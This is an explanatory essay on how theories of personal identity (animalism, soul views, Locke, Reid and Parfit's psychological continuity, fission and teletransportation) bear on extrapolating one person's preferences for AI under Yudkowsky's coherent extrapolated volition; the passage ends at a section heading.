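# Personal identity and the extrapolation of one person's preferences for AI

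## What it means to extrapolate one person's preferences

Extrapolating a person's preferences means working out what they would want after certain changes, such as learning more facts or having longer to think. Moral philosophers have used the idea for well over a century to explain what is good for someone. More recently, AI safety researchers have used it to address what a very capable AI should do for someone whose requests rest on mistakes. Both uses assume that the better-informed person is still the original person, or can at least speak for them. Whether that is true depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time. Philosophers call this the question of personal identity, and they disagree about the answer.

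The usual starting case comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks a helper for that box, but the helper knows the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants box B, since he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was.

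A helper who knows Fred's volition must still decide how to act on it. The helper could hand over box B, explain the mistake, open both boxes, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let Fred go wrong so that he chooses more carefully next time. There are also several accounts of what is wrong with giving him box A. One is that Fred would look back and regret it. Another is that he wanted the diamond's box all along, and "box A" was only his guess at which box that was. A third is that he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. All three accounts agree when the choice is between boxes.

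In Yudkowsky's harder version of the case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is how to write the code for a safe AI. Fred would need years of education to answer, different possible Freds would write different code, and today's Fred might not recognize any of those Freds. Some of his present wishes still apply. He does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

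### What Yudkowsky proposed

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI act on the wishes we would share if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

If Fred knew more, he would choose box B. Thinking faster also includes thinking better. For example, someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would prefer a simpler one after another week's thought. For the third change, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve. Fred claims he wants to do it because Steve hurts people, but he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky includes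 the last change because people form their views among other people, and a model of someone deciding alone in a padded cell would miss that.

Yudkowsky also gives three rough measures of how an extrapolation can go badly. Spread is how unpredictable your extrapolated volition is. For example, there might be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is how much the volition contradicts itself, for example if you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to you as you are now. At short distance you would readily agree with it, at medium distance you would need long education and argument, and at long distance you would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks human helpers should stay at short distance, because people extrapolate badly and like meddling in each other's lives.

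"Coherent" in CEV means that the AI should act only on the parts of people's wishes that cohere, as Yudkowsky explains in a remark quoted in the CEV entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place. The term does not imply that people's wishes will agree. The LessWrong entry also records a looser usage, in which CEV just means what an idealized version of one person would want.

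Yudkowsky wrote in the 2004 text that he expected it to go out of date in late June of that year, then added that it had done so within two days. He had confused a starting procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a picture of a pleasant world to live in. He therefore moved his rules about how much agreement the AI needs before it acts from the procedure to the picture. He also warned that he might scrap CEV altogether in 2005.

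Yudkowsky kept the idea but became less ambitious about when to use it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an undated page from a site of explanatory articles, replaces the diamond example with one about a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. It lists three ways to extrapolate an individual: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. Nothing in the list corresponds to growing up together. The page presents CEV as something a project might agree to attempt with its second advanced AI, after a more limited system has dealt with the immediate danger, and no longer as a plan for the first. In a note added to the page in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing" at all.

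### Why one person comes first

CEV concerns humanity, but it might still require at least a partial solution for extrapolating individuals like Fred, as the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author argue in a LessWrong essay on CEV and moral philosophy. They call the individual version Personal CEV. Yudkowsky's text mostly supports them. Asked how the extrapolation would work, he described a detailed model of each individual mind, to which the AI applies upgrades such as inserting new knowledge, letting the person think for a year, or seeing what they believe after fifty years of growing up. Elsewhere in the same document, he says that the target is a population and that very rough models of individuals might be enough for emergency measures. That lowers the accuracy the AI needs for any one person, but CEV still needs an account of what a correct extrapolation of one person would be, since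 that is what a rough model approximates.

Yudkowsky rejected starting with an AI that gives each individual their own wish. He argued that a collective procedure could later hand everything over to individuals by vote, whereas an individual one would permanently fix the programmers' rules about who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect each other. This objection applies to an AI that settles the future of the world, but it is much weaker against an assistant that works for one person under ordinary laws.

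In describing the improved person, crazy88 and the co-author distinguish idealization from extrapolation. An idealized Fred has certain ideal traits, perhaps unlimited logical insight, and it does not matter how he acquired them. An extrapolated Fred is what the actual Fred would become if he underwent specified changes, and he need not be ideal in any respect. CEV uses extrapolation. The difference matters for identity because an extrapolation specifies each change, so we can ask whether Fred would survive it. If we have only a description of a perfect Fred, we can only judge how closely he resembles the actual one.

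### The older theories

In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick rejects the view that a person's good is whatever they desire, because what they desire can disappoint them once they get it. He then considers whether a lack of later regret would show that someone had chosen well. He says it would not, since some conduct changes what people want, and a man may live out his days as a "contented pig" when he could have been something better. The accounts that agreed about Fred's boxes disagree here, because a choice can be bad for someone precisely because it removes the self who would have regretted it. Sidgwick therefore revises the definition so that a man's good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him. He considers this an admissible meaning of "good" but prefers one in which reason has some authority over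 desire.

In a 1971 passage that crazy88 and a co-author quote, John Rawls identifies a person's good with the plan they would settle on after careful reflection, in light of the facts and of what carrying out the plan would be like. In his 1992 paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes actual preferences from informed ones, the ones a person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, a patient named Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, but medicine A is the one that works, so Ron's informed preference is for A. Harsanyi also counts an addict's considered judgment that they want to quit as their real preference, even when they keep giving in, and he rejects compulsions and self-deceptions as spurious. He admits that nobody can observe an informed preference directly.

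The most exact version comes from the philosopher Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986). Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of their own body, mind, history and surroundings. The result is A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's condition. He doesn't ask what A+ wants for himself, because their needs differ. For example, A may badly need information that A+ already has. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk will make it worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton says that something is non-morally good for A (good for A, whatever its moral worth) if and only if it would satisfy an interest of this kind.

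Philosophers call these ideal advisor theories and still debate them, including David Sobel's objections from the 1990s and newer ones such as Xuanpu Zhuang's in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025). In Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, and Lonnie-Plus's wish only reflects those facts. Railton even suggests that a good enough general theory of how desires vary with beliefs would let us drop the imaginary A+ entirely, in which case it would matter less whether A+ is really A.

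### Defining a person's good and estimating it

Railton is defining what it is for something to be good for a person, whereas an AI has to find out what is good for a person well enough to act on it. crazy88 and the co-author treat this difference as very important. A definition has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, so one strange case can refute it. A procedure for estimating what is good for a person can fail in strange cases and still be acceptable if it is reasonably accurate in the cases that come up.

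Yudkowsky, commenting under their essay, compared the estimator's job to writing a chess program. Telling the program to make good moves is useless. The programmer first needs a test for a won position that a computer can apply, and can then work on approximating the best move. For a person, the corresponding method would be to build a model that predicts their decisions, separate what they value from what they believe, replace their beliefs with the AI's more accurate ones, and run the model again. Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water would then count as wanting water. Yudkowsky conceded that real minds are messier than this, and that idealization and extrapolation, as the essay defined them, may both be insufficient.

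The distinction is sound, but it separates two uses of extrapolated volition that one account can combine. Arbital also presents extrapolated volition as a theory of what "right" means, in which the extrapolated volition of a speaker's brain at a given moment determines what is right for that speaker at that moment. And even an AI with a tolerant procedure for estimating someone's good needs to know whose good it is estimating.

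### Where identity comes in

Two new cups from the same factory are qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are two cups. Fred at five and Fred at fifty are hardly alike, but they are numerically identical, meaning they are one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* explains that the question of our persistence over time is about numerical identity, or whether an earlier being and a later being are one or two. Every extrapolation makes Fred qualitatively different by design, and the worry is that enough of it would produce a different person.

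Questions of personal identity arise as soon as an AI has to identify the person whose preferences it will extrapolate. Yudkowsky gives the examples of infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease. He points out that nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at becoming an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only from what is in that mind might produce a sort of super-infant. An AI that treated the infant as a growing human being, with a normal course of development, would start from different facts and get a different result.

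The question of personal identity arises again in deciding how far the changes may go. Yudkowsky jokes that with no limit, one could replace Fred with a potted plant and read his volition off the waving leaves. He instead starts from the present Fred and moves outward in stages, asking what Fred would count as wisdom if he knew more, then what that wiser Fred would count as wisdom, and keeping track of the growing distance. But this distance measures how hard a result is to explain to Fred, not whether it is still his. Fred might immediately understand something his brother wants, yet be baffled by what he himself will want in forty years.

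Anyone extrapolating a person's preferences must also choose among that person's earlier and later selves, each of whom would have an improved version with its own advice. Harsanyi uses only present preferences. Railton defines a person's good at a given time, counting only interests whose basis exists then, and sets aside the problems that arise as interests change. Yudkowsky takes later selves into account because he wants the AI to heed regrets it can predict. crazy88 and the co-author would let versions of the person from different times vote and bargain.

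What someone thinks about these choices will depend in part on their view of personal identity. The latest PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, from 2020, offered three families of view. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives these shares among the 1,615 who answered the question:

| View | What a person's persistence consists in | Accept or lean toward | Chose only this view |
|---|---|---|---|
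| Psychological | Continuing links of memory, intention, belief and character | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Biological | The continued life of a human organism | 19.1% | 15.6% |
| Further-fact | Something over and above the physical and psychological facts | 14.9% | 13.4% |

Another 31.6% gave some other answer. The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one view. The psychological view was the most popular, but it did not have a majority. The survey had no separate option for a fourth family of views, on which a person's own concerns help to settle who they are.

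Philosophers were less divided on whether someone survives when a digital emulation replaces their brain, with 54.2% answering death and 27.5% survival. An AI that models Fred in software only has to predict what Fred would want. The model does not have to be Fred, so the survey result is not an objection to this approach.

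## Biological and further-fact views of identity

If Fred is a human organism, or if his survival depends on a further fact such as the persistence of a soul, an AI has a definite answer about whose preferences to extrapolate. But neither view requires Fred's values to stay the same, so under either he could survive changes to them that few people would want an AI to make when working out his wishes.

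### The case for animalism

The main biological view is animalism, which the philosopher Eric Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, defines as the claim that each of us is numerically identical with an animal. Animalism allows that a god or a robot might also be a person, and that a human animal might not be a person for its whole life. Most animalists treat "person" as a word like "teenager", for a phase that something goes through, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014). For example, a man called Fred would have become a person at about two, when he became rational and self-aware. If he fell into a permanent vegetative state, he would stop being a person but would still exist.

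Animalists disagree about what an animal needs to keep existing. Olson and Peter van Inwagen think its life processes, such as metabolism and breathing, must continue, so we stop existing when we die. Others, including David Mackie, think the body only has to keep enough of the structure that suits it for life, so a fresh corpse is still the same animal. Neither condition involves memories, beliefs or values.

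Paul Snowdon, who gave animalism its name, thinks it is our default view of ourselves. Most people believe that they were once fetuses, although no adult has any mental continuity with a fetus. Stephan Blatti has argued that denying animalism conflicts with evolution. If we are not animals, our parents weren't either, nor were their parents, and so on through all our ancestors.

The best-known argument for the view is the thinking-animal argument, which Olson sets out in three premises:

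1. There is a human animal sitting in your chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the only thinking being sitting in your chair.

It follows that you are the animal. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Idealists can reject the first premise because they think there are no material objects. So can anyone who thinks that nothing survives the loss of a part. Organisms constantly swap particles, so on that view what seems to be one organism is a series of short-lived lumps of matter. Few opponents of animalism reject the premise on these grounds. Olson points out that doing so would also rule out most of the other things we might be.

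Dualists have traditionally rejected the second premise because they believe no material thing can think. Sydney Shoemaker rejects it for a reason materialists can accept. He thinks mental states have typical effects, as when pain makes someone cry out, and that these effects must occur in the being that has the states. If surgeons moved your cerebrum into another head, your present mental states would have their effects there. Shoemaker infers that any thinking being must go where its psychology goes. An animal would not go with its transplanted cerebrum, so he concludes that animals cannot think. This conclusion is hard to accept because it would have to apply to dogs and porpoises as well as to human animals.

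Other opponents reject the third premise. Lynne Rudder Baker thinks that an animal constitutes you the way a piece of marble constitutes a statue. The two share matter and location but are different things. On her view, the animal has a fully first-person perspective only because it constitutes a person. Harold Noonan accepts that the animal thinks first-person thoughts but claims that its word "I" refers to the person. Olson objects that such views imply there are two thinkers wherever there seems to be one, and that you could never know which of them you were. In *Thinking Animals and Epistemology*, Brueckner and Buford reply that this objection rests on an implausible assumption about knowledge.

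A more serious difficulty is that similar arguments seem to support absurd conclusions. There is also a head in your chair, and it seems to be thinking. If you are the only thinker there, you are a head. The same reasoning would make you all of your body except your right leg. Van Inwagen can block these arguments because he thinks particles make up a larger thing only when they form a living organism, so on his view, strictly speaking, there are no heads. But Olson admits that this will satisfy only those who already accept van Inwagen's theory. The thinking-animal argument is therefore better at showing the problems with rival views than at proving animalism.

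### The transplanted cerebrum

The main objection to animalism comes from an imagined operation. Surgeons remove Fred's cerebrum, the part of the brain that supports his memory and thought, and put it into another living body that has none. The recipient remembers Fred's life, shares his values and believes he is Fred, and most people agree with him. But no animal has moved, since a detached cerebrum is no more an organism than a detached liver is. The animal that was there before the operation has stayed behind and may still be breathing. So if the recipient is Fred, Fred was never that animal.

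If the surgeons moved the whole brain, including the brainstem that regulates the body, an animalist could follow van Inwagen in treating the brain as a pared-down animal. As Hummel (2018) points out in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, Fred would then go with his brain on either theory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) adds to the story that Fred robbed someone before the operation. The recipient remembers the robbery and looks forward to getting away with it. According to animalism, he is not the man who committed it, so he does not deserve punishment if only the culprit can deserve it.

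David DeGrazia replies that in the world as we know it, nobody's psychology continues without their organism, so our practical concerns almost always coincide with animal identity. That is true, but it doesn't explain why we have those concerns. Fred looks forward to tomorrow because someone will wake up with his mind, and it seems irrelevant that this person will also be the same organism.

Olson concedes more in his reply, since he thinks practical concern need not follow identity. We usually care more about who has inherited someone's psychology than about who is the same animal, and because the two go together in real life, we easily mistake one for the other. The transplant case would then show whom we care about but not who the recipient is. Hummel argues more broadly that identity and practical concern are largely neutral to each other, and that practical concerns contaminate our intuitions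 about transplants.

Olson's reply makes animalism consistent with our reactions, but it makes identity less useful for extrapolation. If being the same animal gives Fred no special reason to care about a future person, it gives him no special reason to defer to an improved one either. The reply also does not address a puzzle from Mark Johnston. Halfway through the operation, the cerebrum is in a dish and, we may suppose, still conscious. If Fred is the animal on the table, someone else is thinking in the dish, and the surgeons created that person merely by cutting tissue away.

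### The further-fact view

In *Substance Dualism*, Swinburne (2009) argues that even a complete account of someone's body and mental life could leave open whether that person had survived. He imagines that disease destroys the right half of his brain, and doctors replace it with tissue from his identical twin. The disease then spreads, and they replace the left half too. Swinburne finds it absurd to say that he would survive if the old and new halves had worked together for two minutes, but not if they had done so for only one. He draws the same lesson from a case in which surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body.

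Swinburne concludes that a person's survival is a further truth about who has the thoughts, beyond which thoughts there are. He also holds that a thing lasts only through the continuity of its parts. Since no physical part settles whether he survives, he infers that he has a non-physical part, his soul. On his view, his soul could have had quite different thoughts and desires and still have been his, and someone else could share all his mental and physical properties without being him.

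A further fact need not involve a soul. Baker thinks that animals constitute us, and she calls her view of identity a "simple view", the usual name for views on which identity doesn't consist in physical or psychological continuity.

Snowdon (2021), in *Swinburne on Physicalism and Personal Identity*, doubts that the hard cases support so much. People tend to assume there must be a definite answer about whether they will survive, but they could be wrong. Even if there is always an answer, it might be a basic fact that one degree of continuity is enough and another is not. Swinburne also has to stop explaining somewhere, since he can only say that the simple view just is true. Berger, in *A Dilemma for the Soul Theory of Personal Identity*, adds that if souls change over time, we need to ask what makes a later soul the same as an earlier one.

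### One procedure, two descriptions

Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, imagines a machine that exchanges the information in the brains of two people, A and B. Afterward, the person in A's body has B's memories and character, and vice versa. Before A and B enter the machine, the experimenter announces that one of the resulting people will get $100,000 and the other will be tortured. He asks A and B to choose selfishly who gets which.

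Suppose A wants the money to go to the person in B's body, but the experimenter tortures that person instead. The victim remembers making A's choice and complains that the experimenter ignored it. The person in A's body remembers making B's choice and is delighted. A and B seem to have swapped bodies.

Williams then tells a different story. Someone who has you in his power says that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that you will first forget this warning and everything else you now remember, and that he will give you false memories copied from another living person's brain. None of this seems to be a reason to stop being afraid. Yet it is one side of the procedure in the first story, and this time you seem to stay in your body.

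To find out where the two stories part, Williams sets out six cases, each ending with the torture of the person in A's body:

1. An operation gives A total amnesia.
2. It also changes his character.
3. It also gives him invented memories.
4. The new character and memories fit a real person, B.
5. The surgeons copy them from B's brain and leave B as he was.
6. They also copy A's character and memories into B.

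A clearly has reason to fear the first case, and no later step seems to remove that reason. The last step changes only what happens to somebody else. If A has moved to B's body in case 6, then the person now in A's body isn't A, and neither is the person in A's body in case 5, who is exactly the same. A would then not exist in case 5, and we would have to find an earlier step that destroyed him.

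Williams considers calling the matter undecidable, but A can't use that answer because he can't half-expect the pain. Settling the matter by convention, as lawyers can settle who owns a piece of property, doesn't help either, because a decision about words gives A no reason to redirect his fear. Williams ends by tentatively advising A to pass the pain to the person in B's body, and admits that this would be risky.

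The case weakens the transplant objection to animalism by showing how much our verdicts depend on how the story is told, but it doesn't show that we go where our bodies go. *Williams on the Self and the Future* (Ninan 2021) adds a third story, in which your captor says that you will wake tomorrow in a strange body with your mind intact, and that he will torture you there. You would be just as afraid. From the inside, we can imagine both staying in our bodies and leaving them, given the same physical and psychological facts. Ninan argues that these judgments together favor the simple view, though he leaves open whether they are true. Both first-person stories begin by assuming that the victim is you, so our ability to follow them is rather weak evidence about what survival consists in.

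Williams uses pain as his example because people suffer from it whatever they believe or value. He contrasts it with a fear of heights. Someone who fears heights may dread being on a mountain tomorrow, but has less reason for dread if the fear will be gone by then. Most of the preferences an AI would extrapolate are more like the fear of heights than like pain. Even if A is right to fear pain in his old body, it doesn't follow that his present tastes and projects should govern that body's future.

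### What this means for extrapolation

For an animalist, an AI acting for Fred should keep track of a particular organism. The infant, the adult and the old man with dementia are all Fred. Conjoined twins with two heads and one body are a harder case. Jeff McMahan counts them as two people but only one animal. If he is right, an AI that tracked organisms would treat two people with separate wishes as one client. Swinburne's view also gives a definite answer, but in his hard cases nobody could discover it. In ordinary life he expects the soul to go with the brain, so an AI would pick out the same person as the animalist does.

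Neither view determines which of Fred's possible preferences the AI should act on. Suppose the AI modeled a version of Fred whose values had all been replaced with those of Steve, the man he hates. Fred's organism and his soul could both survive that change, so the extrapolation would be acceptable if Fred's survival were the only requirement. Animalism does rule out Yudkowsky's potted plant, but not an extrapolation that amounts to brainwashing.

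The limit has to come from somewhere else, possibly from Fred's present attitude to the changes themselves. Williams observes that many people are appalled by the prospect of contented madness, although they wouldn't mind it once they were mad. An AI could respect that attitude without any theory of identity. Another possible source is psychological connectedness, which an animalist can treat as important while denying that it makes anyone the same person.

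The two views also affect how an AI should treat a software model of Fred. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Animalism and Personal Identity* (2021) explains that, if animalism is true, nobody can survive by uploading their consciousness to a virtual reality, so for an animalist the model is never Fred. For Swinburne, even a perfect match with Fred's mind would not guarantee that the model was Fred. On both views, the model's output can only be evidence of what Fred would want.

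That is enough for modest extrapolations. The helper who knows where the diamond is isn't Fred either, but can still be right that Fred would want box B. The evidence concerns a fact about what Fred himself would choose if he learned more, and a human organism can certainly survive learning more.

Proposals that treat the model's agreement as Fred's own consent, or its vote as his vote, are harder to defend. If the living Fred objects, the model's output is a forecast about him that conflicts with what he says, and no one can justify following the forecast over his objection by saying that the model is Fred.

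Animalism is also a problem for very distant extrapolations. Railton's ideal advisor has unlimited powers of thought, which perhaps no human organism could have. Adding hardware may not help, because Olson thinks that no animal could be even partly inorganic. On his view, an animal with an artificial limb is a smaller animal with something attached. By the same reasoning, a Fred who did most of his thinking on added hardware would be an organism attached to a computer, and it would be unclear whether the resulting opinions were his. An animalist could limit the question to what Fred would want after changes his organism could undergo, such as a year of study. Alternatively, they could treat the more powerful mind as an outside expert on Fred, but then Fred would need a reason to trust its advice other than that the advice was his own.

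## Psychological continuity and the claim that identity is not what matters

On a psychological view of identity, Fred survives only if enough of his mind carries over into the later person. An AI that replaced all his memories, beliefs and values with Steve's at once would no longer be modeling Fred, so this view sets a limit on extrapolation that animalism and the soul theory do not. But psychological continuity comes in degrees, and many small changes can add up to a large one. Derek Parfit worked out the view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), to which much of the later debate responds. He concluded that sometimes there is no answer to whether a later person is the same person as an earlier one, and that identity is not what fundamentally matters in survival.

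### Locke's test and its critics

John Locke proposed in the 1690s that a person today is the same as an earlier person if they are conscious of the earlier person's thoughts and actions, which readers usually take to mean remembering them. For Locke, it makes no difference which body or soul the consciousness belongs to. If someone's little finger were cut off and their consciousness went with it, he would say the finger was now the same self that had cared about the whole body the day before.

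Locke wanted his account to explain responsibility as well as survival. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that punishing people for deeds they could not remember would be no different from creating them to be miserable.

Thomas Reid replied to Locke in 1785 with the case of the brave officer. A boy of ten steals apples from an orchard. At forty, as an officer, he captures an enemy flag and still remembers stealing the apples. At eighty, as a retired general, he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten stealing the apples. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy. Identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), so the general must be the boy. But the general remembers nothing the boy did, so by the same test he is not the boy.

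Joseph Butler had already accused Locke of arguing in a circle. People can remember only their own experiences. To tell whether Fred really remembers stealing apples, or only seems to, we must first know whether he stole them. Butler concluded that memory can reveal who someone was but cannot make them that person.

Locke's test is also too strict. Parfit could not remember putting on his shirt that morning, though he was certainly the one who did it. It is also hard to believe that a man with amnesia has ceased to exist.

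### Parfit's repairs

To answer Butler, Parfit uses a wider notion called quasi-memory, which Sydney Shoemaker had discussed in 1970. Someone has an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if they seem to remember it, somebody did have it, and it caused the apparent memory in the right kind of way. The definition does not require the two to be the same person, so it does not presuppose identity. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of our own experiences.

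In Parfit's example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into the brain of Jane, who has never been to Italy. She wakes up seeming to remember lightning over Venice that forked and struck a bell tower and a tugboat's funnel. Paul saw this happen and kept a newspaper report of it. Jane can conclude that she knows how the lightning looked to Paul, without believing that she was there. A few such quasi-memories would not make her Paul.

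Parfit then adds other links between a person's earlier and later life. Fred may form an intention on Monday and carry it out on Tuesday, or he may keep the same belief, desire or character trait. Each of these links is a direct psychological connection, and psychological connectedness consists of such connections. There might be several thousand between Fred today and Fred yesterday, or only one.

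Strong connectedness requires enough of these connections. Parfit admits that no exact figure would be plausible, but he suggests that there are enough if the number over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people, regardless of how many a particular person started with.

Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. This answers Reid's objection because the general, although he has few direct connections with the boy, is strongly connected to himself yesterday, and so on back through seventy years. In an earlier article, Parfit (1973) compared continuity to being someone's relative, which is not a matter of degree, since a cousin is as much a relative as a sister is, and connectedness to being a close relative, which is.

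On the resulting account, a later person is Fred if they are psychologically continuous with him, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is continuous with him in the same way. Defenders disagree about which causes are the right kind. The narrow version requires the normal cause, which includes the survival of Fred's brain. A wider version accepts any reliable cause, and the widest accepts any cause.

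This disagreement affects extrapolation. Under the narrow version, Fred's character can change radically through aging, experience or his own efforts without breaking continuity. Continuity of character would end if someone tampered with his brain and radically changed his character in a way he did not want. Among Yudkowsky's possible upgrades, letting Fred think for a year looks like a normal cause, but inserting knowledge directly into his mind does not.

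Parfit prefers the wider versions. He compares an unusual cause to an artificial eye that gives a blind person the same visual experiences as a natural one. We might argue about whether to call this seeing, but it would be just as useful and pleasant. He defines Relation R as connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause, and he thinks any cause qualifies.

### Teletransportation

Parfit opens his discussion with a story in which a traveler enters a booth on Earth and presses a button. A scanner destroys his body while recording the state of every cell. A machine on Mars receives the record and builds an exact copy out of new matter. The copy, which Parfit calls a Replica, remembers pressing the button and has the same cut on his lip from that morning's shave.

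Some people think the traveler has arrived on Mars, and others think he has died. Parfit argues that if there is no soul or other further fact, both sides agree about everything that happens. Someone on Mars has the traveler's whole psychology but a new brain. Saying that the Replica "isn't really him" only restates that the brain is new. So the traveler should ask how much the new brain matters in itself, and Parfit thinks it matters very little. He compares wanting to keep the old brain to wanting one's original wedding ring instead of a perfect duplicate. The wish is understandable, but it would be irrational to give up a great deal for it.

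In the second half of the story, a new scanner leaves the traveler's body intact but damages his heart. He walks out of the booth and learns that he will die within days. He talks to his Replica over a video link, and the Replica promises to look after his family and finish his book. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case. The two men seem to be different people, since the Replica feels nothing when the traveler pinches himself. The traveler's prospects therefore seem almost as bad as ordinary death.

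Parfit denies this. He had taken sleeping pills that erased his memory of the last half hour before sleep. Any intentions he formed in that half hour would be gone by morning, and he once found a letter to himself under his razor. He was on a short branch of his own life, which ended when he fell asleep, but he had no reason to regard falling asleep as death. The traveler's last days are a similar branch, except that they overlap with the Replica's life. Parfit thinks a brief overlap makes little difference, but a long one would matter more. If the Replica had split off forty years ago and lived his own life since, the Replica's survival would be a much poorer substitute for the traveler's.

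Parfit admits that teletransportation is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe. The philosopher Thomas Nagel disagreed with him. Nagel thought that he was essentially his brain, and that a replica's survival would not be as good as his own. The case can't settle their disagreement, because Parfit's reading of it already assumes that no further fact separates traveling from dying, and he needs another argument for that assumption.

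### The combined spectrum

The argument begins from Williams's series of cases, in which a man faces torture after losing his memories and his character. Parfit turns these cases into a continuous range. A surgeon has many switches, and each one replaces a few of your memories with Napoleon's or makes your character slightly more like his. You would clearly survive the first switch. It is hard to believe that any single further switch could end your life, so it seems you would survive all of them.

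Parfit then describes a range of physical changes, in which surgeons replace 1% of your cells with exact duplicates, or 50%, or all of them. Again, it is hard to believe that replacing a few more cells could determine whether you survive, so you seem to survive in every case.

The combined spectrum combines physical and psychological change. At the near end, the surgeons do nothing. A little further along, they replace some of your cells with slightly different ones, and the person who wakes up enjoys acting and has eyes a bit like Greta Garbo's. Near the far end, the person has a few of your habits but is otherwise just like Garbo at thirty. At the far end, the surgeons destroy your body and build a copy of Garbo from new matter. Nobody could think this person is you, so we can no longer say that you survive in every case.

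That leaves two possibilities. There may be a sharp line somewhere in the range, where a few cells and one small psychological change determine whether you wake up or cease to exist. No experiment could find such a line. At some point the people who woke up would start to deny being you, but in such cases a person's belief about who they are doesn't prove who they are. Or there may be cases in the middle where "Will that be me?" has no answer. Parfit finds this second possibility much easier to believe.

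Parfit calls such a question empty. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If no rule covers the situation, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club. But someone who knows who met, when and under what rules knows everything that happened. On his reductionist view, people are like clubs in this respect. Someone who knew exactly which of your cells and psychological features would remain would know everything about what was going to happen to you.

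Further-fact theorists can accept the sharp line instead. Swinburne already believes that hard cases have answers nobody could discover. Parfit grants that souls might have existed and describes what could have counted as evidence for them. For example, brain damage might have left people's psychology untouched up to some point and then replaced it completely. Or a Japanese woman might have remembered burying a bracelet as a Celtic warrior, and archaeologists might have found it in the place she described. But we observe that psychology depends on the brain and that damage can weaken it by any amount.

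A believer in souls could reply, without contradiction, that the soul need not have any observable effects. But then another soul could replace yours at any moment, and neither you nor anyone else would notice. An AI could not use this kind of replacement to decide when an extrapolation had gone too far.

Drawing an arbitrary line wouldn't help much either. We could agree that someone with 50% of your cells and psychology is you and that someone with 49% isn't, but Parfit points out that this agreement could not make the first case as good as survival and the second as bad as death.

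### Fission

The combined spectrum suggests that identity can be indeterminate. Parfit uses a different case to argue that identity is not what matters. Suppose that Fred is one of three identical triplets, that his body is failing, and that his brothers have fatal brain injuries. Suppose also that either half of Fred's brain could support his whole mental life. The argument then runs as follows:

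1. Fred would survive if surgeons moved his whole brain into a brother's body.
2. People have survived with only one working hemisphere, so Fred would also survive if surgeons moved one half of his brain and destroyed the other.
3. Now suppose they move both halves, one into each brother. Two men wake up with Fred's memories, character and intentions.
4. Fred can't be both men, since they are two people who could go on to live on different continents. Nothing could make him one of them rather than the other. The best description is that he is neither.
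5. But Fred's relation to each man is exactly the relation that was enough for survival in step 2. The only difference is that it now holds twice.
6. So everything that matters in survival can be present without identity.

Parfit compares someone who dreads fission as they would dread death to someone who hears of a drug that doubles their lifespan and thinks that taking it would kill them. The only difference is that the extra years in fission run concurrently. Fission might even suit a man who wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher, although it could complicate his marriage.

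The operation is probably impossible, because surgeons could not divide the lower brain without damaging it. Parfit replies that the strangest part, the division of a single stream of consciousness, has already happened. His evidence comes from patients whose surgeons treated severe epilepsy by cutting the fibers between the hemispheres. In tests, some of them responded to what appeared in one half of their visual field while seeming unaware of the other half.

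He also expresses the argument as a formula. Let PI stand for personal identity, R for Relation R, and U for the fact that R holds with only one future person:

PI = R + U

If identity matters a great deal and R matters only a little, then U must account for the difference. But U concerns somebody else. Suppose that surgeons have successfully placed half of Fred's brain in one brother, Jack, and are about to place the other half in another brother, Bill. Fred survives as Jack if the second transplant fails, but does not survive if it succeeds. It is hard to see how the outcome of Bill's operation could decide whether Fred's relation to the man in Jack's bed is worth having.

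An animalist might reject the first step, at least if the surgeons move only the cerebrum, but may still face the problem. *All the World's a Stage*, a paper on how things persist, notes that the same conflict would arise if bodily continuity were what mattered and it could also branch.

### Two people all along

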